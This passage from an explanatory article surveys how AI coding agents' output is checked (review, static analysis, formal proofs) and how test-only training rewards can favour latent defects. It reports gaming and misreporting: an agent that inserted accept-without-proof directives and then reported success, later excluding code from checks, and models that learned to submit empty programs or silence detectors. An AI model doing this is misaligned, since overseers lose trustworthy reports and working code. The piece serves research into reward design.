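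This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and reviewing a change already known to be faulty is easier than routine review. The investigators knew which pull requests to test and could recognise the right answer among the comments. In routine use, somebody would have had to notice the same comment among many others and believe it. Anthropic doesn't report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so the separate effects of the better model and the added context are unclear. It also doesn't say whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code.

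### Can a prediction tell reviewers where to look?

When reviewers can't check all the code closely, it would help to know which code is most likely to cause trouble. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) trained models to predict, when an agent's changes were merged, whether anyone would later modify the files it had changed. They used 6,661 files, of which 79.7% were modified before the study ended.

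The best models that used the words in the code scored an AUC of 0.70, meaning that they ranked a file that was later modified above one that wasn't 70% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. A simple formula that used only a file's size and its number of recent changes, both easy to look up, scored 0.78. The words that the models relied on didn't point to the lines that people later changed, and predictions of when a change would come were barely better than chance.

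These predictions cover all kinds of changes, including new features, so they are only loosely related to defects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' merges that later needed a verified fix looked almost the same when merged as those that didn't, apart from the link with the number of commits described earlier. Predictions for each file are also little help with a defect that should be repaired elsewhere. Even with a perfect warning about the wholesaler's pricing code, the reviewer would still have to think of withdrawals.

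### Static analysis

A static analyser is a program that reads code by fixed rules, without running it. It can check paths through the code that no test has taken, whereas a run-time assertion checks a condition only when a run reaches it. But an analyser can check only properties that somebody has stated, and most tools come with general ones, such as never dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array.

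The analyser can't work out exactly what every path will do, so it usually reports any problem it can't rule out, including some that can't occur. According to studies cited in *Memoir* (2026), false-alarm rates above 50% are common on real projects. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 alarms from the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent and found that 328 were false. Developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each alarm, so checking the false ones alone would take about 55 to 109 hours.

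Language models can do much of this checking. In the best method Du and colleagues tested, static analysis works out the conditions under which the suspected bug could occur, and a model then judges whether they can all hold. This removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, which would leave between 7 and 20 of the 328, while keeping most of the real ones. Across all the methods tested, checking an alarm took at most two minutes and cost at most 12 cents. This makes static analysis much cheaper to use, at least for common types of bug.

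No general rule would flag the discount cache, because a stale discount is still a valid number. The wholesaler's team could write its own rule requiring any function that changes a discount in the database to also clear its cache entry. An analyser with this rule would have flagged the withdrawal code on day 0 and identified the function that didn't clear the entry. Few signals lead so directly to a root cause, but this one depends on someone thinking of the rule first.

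### What does a proof leave out?

Formal proof goes further and shows that a program has a stated property for every possible input. This used to take a great deal of expert work, but with agents it takes much less. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software and its proofs, using GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8. The GNATprove tool verified all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that must hold for the code to meet its specification. One encryption module took about six hours of human supervision, while a comparable one took a junior developer about six weeks.

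The software still contained defects. In its code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two of the values used to calculate each encryption key. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the two computers could exchange opening messages, but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs correctly showed that the SSH code couldn't crash from errors such as an overflow, but nobody had stated the order of the values as a property to prove.

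The other defect was in the encryption module FrodoKEM, which comes in several sizes. The agent wrote code that was right only for the smallest size. The code passed every proof obligation and matched the official test values for that size. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. A different test, or a different program exchanging data with the code, could find these defects because it wasn't based on the agent's misunderstanding.

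Agents can also weaken a proof to make it pass. When an agent couldn't prove some obligations in another module, it added an instruction that makes the tool accept a statement without proof, then reported success. Philipp caught this by reading the code and banned the practice, but the agent later excluded whole sections of code from checking instead. An overseer can search for both automatically, though some exclusions are legitimate, so a person has to judge them.

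For the discount cache, the property to prove would be that every cached discount equals the one in the database. The proof would fail before the merge, at the withdrawal code, where the defect is. The tool would need an accurate description of how the database behaves, because it can't check the database's own code. A person or agent who thought to state this property would probably also have remembered to clear the cache.

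With a proof, the reader therefore checks the specification instead of the code, and the specification is usually shorter. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) describes a way to check it. One model translates the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, and another judges whether the translation matches the request. This can catch a specification that is narrower than the request. It wouldn't have helped the wholesaler, whose original request left out withdrawals.

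## What does an agent learn when its reward comes before the failure?

Reviews and proofs check a change after an agent has written it, while training affects what the agent writes. Training for coding agents relies heavily on tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a number called a reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

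*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, describes a typical setup for coding tasks. The agent runs commands in a sandbox until it finishes, which can take hundreds of steps. The software then copies in the tests, runs them and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using tests as the main reward for bug fixing wherever a project has them.

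Many training methods have the model attempt the same task several times, then make attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *LEGO-RL* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. This is the case when eight attempts all pass, even if one contains a defect that will crash the program in two months.

The scoring window is the part of a program's life, real or simulated, that the tests cover before the agent gets its reward. If a defect stays dormant longer than this window, the failure it causes can't lower the reward. In training, the agent that wrote the wholesaler's discount cache would have earned a reward of 1 on day 0, and the error on day 70 would have come too late to change it.

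### Two patches that pass

If the reward also penalises cost, training can favour the defect. Computation is expensive, so developers have good reason to reward agents for using less of it. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), for example, describes a reward that can include a criterion for staying within a reasonable number of steps.

Suppose a passing patch earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of computation. In one attempt, the agent searches for other code that depends on its change, uses 4 units and earns 0.80. In another, it skips the search, uses 2 units and earns 0.90, although this patch has a 20% chance of causing a failure after 60 days. The second attempt earns more than the average of 0.85, so training makes the agent more likely to skip the search.

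If the reward could include a penalty for the later failure, the careless patch would be worth, on average, 0.90 minus 0.2 times the penalty. A penalty above 0.5 would bring this average below 0.80 and reverse the preference.

Test rewards don't always make agents careless, because care can also improve the chance of passing. If the careful approach passes 95% of the time and the careless one 80%, their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.70, so training favours care. An agent that learns to check its work for this reason may also avoid some defects that would have surfaced much later.

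### What happens when tests are the only reward?

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a training effect of this kind. In one set of tasks, SafeSQL, models wrote short programs that look things up in a database. A common mistake in such programs is to paste a user's text straight into the database query, which lets an attacker insert their own commands (SQL injection). The program works correctly for ordinary users, so the defect can stay dormant until somebody attacks it.

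The researchers trained the same model with different rewards. For the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, the results on 85 test tasks were:

| Reward used in training | Passed the tests | No injection defect found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Static analysis only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and static analysis | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

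With tests as the only reward, the model became much better at passing them but almost stopped writing safe queries, presumably because pasting text into the query was an easier way to get the right answer. Two smaller versions of the model changed in the same way.

The effect varied a lot between tasks. On a broader set of security tasks, the share of the largest model's programs with no detected defect fell only from 39.0% to 34.8%. On a set of maintainability tasks, that share hardly changed. The models were small and are now old, and the programs were short. Still, the SafeSQL result is direct evidence that rewarding a model for passing tests can remove a good coding practice that the tests don't check.

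Combining the two rewards worked well, but the same analyser supplied the reward and gave the perfect score. The tests-only result doesn't have this weakness, because that model never received the analyser's verdict. Rewarding clean code alone is risky. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues found that the model learned to submit empty programs or comments, which contain no defects.

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models and added independent measures. Kadam trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 on feedback from tests and static analysers, using reinforcement learning and two other methods. Given the same number of attempts per task, the trained models wrote code with 2.5 to 6.7 fewer maintainability problems per 1,000 lines than the untrained models did. But a separate language model's judgements of readability and maintainability differed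 little between the two, and most of the other independent measures showed no clear gain. The models seem mainly to have learned to avoid what the analysers flag.

### Could the reward wait for the failure?

A more direct remedy would be to wait for a failure and then penalise the change that caused it. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of many actions caused a result.

Suppose a team merges 500 changes in the 60 days before a failure. Splitting a penalty of 1 equally among them lowers the reward for each change by 0.002. An agent still gains 0.10 by being careless, so the penalty has practically no effect.

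Somebody therefore has to trace the failure to the right change. If they succeed with probability q, and otherwise blame an unrelated change, the careless patch loses an average of 0.2 × q. That outweighs the 0.10 it saved only if q is above one half. The agent built by Lyu and colleagues found 37% of the responsible changes when the repair was in files that those changes hadn't touched, as in the discount cache. At that rate the average loss is 0.074, which is still less than the carelessness saved. A larger penalty could make the loss exceed the saving, but it would also penalize wrongly blamed changes more heavily.

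Waiting for failures to appear would slow training, too. Ten rounds with a 60-day wait in each would take at least 600 days, and newer models would have replaced the one in training long before then. A live project also merges only one version of each change, so there are no other attempts at the same task to compare it with.

Even when the change that caused the failure has been identified, the penalty is a single number for a session with hundreds of steps. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that ordinary test rewards already have this problem, because one number doesn't show which steps were useful in a failed attempt or wasted in a successful one.

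A team could avoid the wait by training on past failures. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), another survey, suggests but does not test that an agent could learn from a large collection of old bug reports, code changes and test results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which draws on practical experience of training coding agents, says that developers already do something similar with user feedback, extracting it from old logs for the next round of training. The logs would still have to show which change caused the failure.

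### Scoring the steps or the quality of the work

A scorer can also rate an agent's individual steps while it works. If an agent adds a discount cache without looking for code that changes discounts, the scorer could give that step a low score the same day. *VeriGate* (2026) summarises the trade-off. Rewards based on outcomes are reliable if the tests are, but they don't directly show which steps were useful. A step scorer gives much more detail, but it is usually a trained model, so it can be biased, and an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes.

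A checklist, often called a rubric, can guide the scorer. In *SWE-TRACE*, a model writes a checklist for each task, which can cover the files that should matter and any invariant the edit must preserve. For the cache, an item such as "clear the entry whenever a discount changes" would lead the scorer to penalise the missing line before anyone withdrew a discount. But the model that writes the checklist has to think of withdrawals, just as the agent had to.

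*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether models rewarded only for their final judgment of an attempt can learn to find wrong steps. The models got better at finding the first wrong step in agents' logs, by 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points for two models that reason at length and 2.5 for one that doesn't. The gains were smaller than in mathematics. One reason the paper gives is that agents can fail by leaving out an action, as in the cache defect, and then the log may contain no clearly wrong step.

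A scorer can also judge a whole attempt without running any tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this, partly because test results can't rank two attempts that both pass. Using its scores in training substantially improved coding agents. But the researchers found that two scorers almost equally good at choosing between finished attempts could give very different results when used as training rewards.

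*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that its checklists revealed kinds of failure that the available tests might miss, but it leaves using the checklists as training rewards to future work.

Test rewards can be stricter. The tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) give partial credit for each requirement, but no reward if the agent breaks any existing behaviour that the tests protect. This discourages carelessness about old features, provided that those features have tests. The agent never sees the tests for the new behaviour, so it has to decide what to check.

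### Bringing the failure into the scoring window

Sanitizers and race detectors report some defects before those defects do visible harm, so they are natural candidates for a reward signal. Each attempt could run its tests with AddressSanitizer or a race detector switched on, and receive no reward if the tool reports an error. The training results above come from static analysers, so any estimate of how well this would work is an inference from how the tools behave.

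Suppose the 20% risk in the two-patch example comes from a data race, and a report from the race detector cancels the 1 point for passing. Being careful is then worthwhile only if the detector catches more than half of these races during the tests. That requires good tests, but in the study by Cai and colleagues, Claude Code's tests missed most of the memory accesses that could conflict.

Compute also limits how rewards can be designed. *Rufus-Air* used only about 4,000 tasks for its coding stage, and it notes that each reward takes a lot of compute because it requires starting a sandbox and running tests. A race detector would slow the tests and add to that compute. Static checks need much less, and *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes them as a low-compute reward that gives more detail than a pass or fail.

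An agent could also learn to prevent race reports without fixing the bug. For example, if it locks a balance separately for the read and the write, the detector no longer reports a race, but orders are still lost. If the reward depends only on having no race reports, this edit would earn the same reward as a proper repair.

Neither tool would detect the stale discount. Assigning the reward only after running the simulated quarter suggested earlier would lengthen the scoring window. The agent's cache would then score 0 if the simulation included a withdrawal followed by another order.

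### Tasks that build on the agent's own code

Another way to lengthen the window is to make an agent keep working on a program it has already changed. If its first change makes the second one harder, the problem appears within hours. Several benchmarks test agents this way, but their results don't show what would happen if the same tasks were used to reward agents during training.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs over 196 stages in total. One program starts as a search tool for Python code, and the agent later has to add other languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. The agent starts each stage in a fresh session with the existing code and a new description of what the program should do, but it can't see the tests.

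GPT 5.5, the best of 15 models, passed 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole program. To pass a stage, the code also had to pass the tests from every earlier stage, so one early mistake could make it fail every later stage. When the researchers ignored the earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages.

The code also became more tangled. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in functions that were already complex. The same happened in 53% of 473 Python projects on GitHub, though a long-established project isn't a perfect comparison for a program built from scratch. Telling agents to avoid sloppy code made their code cleaner at the start but generally didn't slow its decline. It also lowered GPT 5.5's pass rate to 9.2% of stages.

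*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from the histories of real projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. (The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).) In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, and another agent changes the code to meet them.

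The benchmark's score can give more weight to later rounds. If aᵢ is the progress towards the later version's test results after round i, the score is

(γ × a₁ + γ² × a₂ + … ) / (γ + γ² + … ),

where γ is at least 1. Suppose one agent gets 60% of the way in the first round and then makes no further progress, while a slower one reaches 20%, then 60%, then 90%. With γ = 1, every round counts equally, and they score 0.60 and 0.57. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the scores become 0.60 and 0.71. A training reward of this form would favour code that is easier to build on.

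Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of them. The benchmark runs ordinary tests after every round, so a defect that none of them triggers stays hidden throughout. The 233 days therefore don't mean that the benchmark can expose defects that stay dormant that long.

Two other studies compared agents' code with people's code as a starting point for the next task. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the contents of working functions, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. Agents then tried to resolve a further issue, starting from either the rewritten code or the original human code.

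The agents did worse in 12 of 16 comparisons when starting from agents' code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity generally didn't predict which tasks the agents would do worse on. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. The first round of tests had missed these differences, and some seem to have mattered later.

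Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*. They gave agents 100 sequences of three real changes and ran each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass.

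Most of the damage came from mistakes that nobody had pointed out. In 68% of cases, the agent's starting code already failed hidden tests for an earlier task, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. In one case, an agent working on the unidiff library split its input into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in its next change. But when the agent's code had passed all the earlier tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code.

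Patel and colleagues also kept only code that passed its tests, so the two studies reach different conclusions about whether such code is a worse foundation. The difference may come from the tasks or from the models, which were newer in Pan and colleagues' study. Both studies suggest that wrong behaviour left in the code harms later work more than untidiness does.

If a follow-up task were worth 1 point in the two-patch example, training would favour the careful patch only if careless code lowered the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The average gap that Pan and colleagues found is smaller than that, and the largest gap that Patel and colleagues found is slightly bigger. Both studies compare agents' code with people's, so they give only a sense of scale. The reward would also be noisy. It takes about 400 attempts on each kind of code to reliably distinguish a 45% success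 rate from a 55% one. The follow-up also has to involve the defect. Adding a new currency to the wholesaler's program, for example, probably wouldn't expose the stale cache.

### Will stronger models write sounder code anyway?

These rewards would matter less if more capable models wrote sounder code anyway, and some evidence suggests that they do. Kadam compared thirteen current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The ones that solved more programming-contest problems also wrote code with far fewer maintainability and security issues. The correlations were −0.96 and −0.97, though three much weaker models probably strengthened them. Chen and colleagues found that newer models always scored higher at long-term maintenance than older ones from the same company.

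Special rewards may still be necessary despite this trend. The companies may already have used some of them to train their stronger models, in which case those rewards would have caused part of the trend.

The improvement isn't uniform either. In the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, the average share of complexity in already complex functions fell from 73% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT 5.5, but rose from 70% to 76% over three versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.7.

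On SusVibes, a benchmark of security-sensitive tasks in real projects, Kadam found that every leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. A reward based only on the functional tests would give full credit to code that passes them but fails the security tests.
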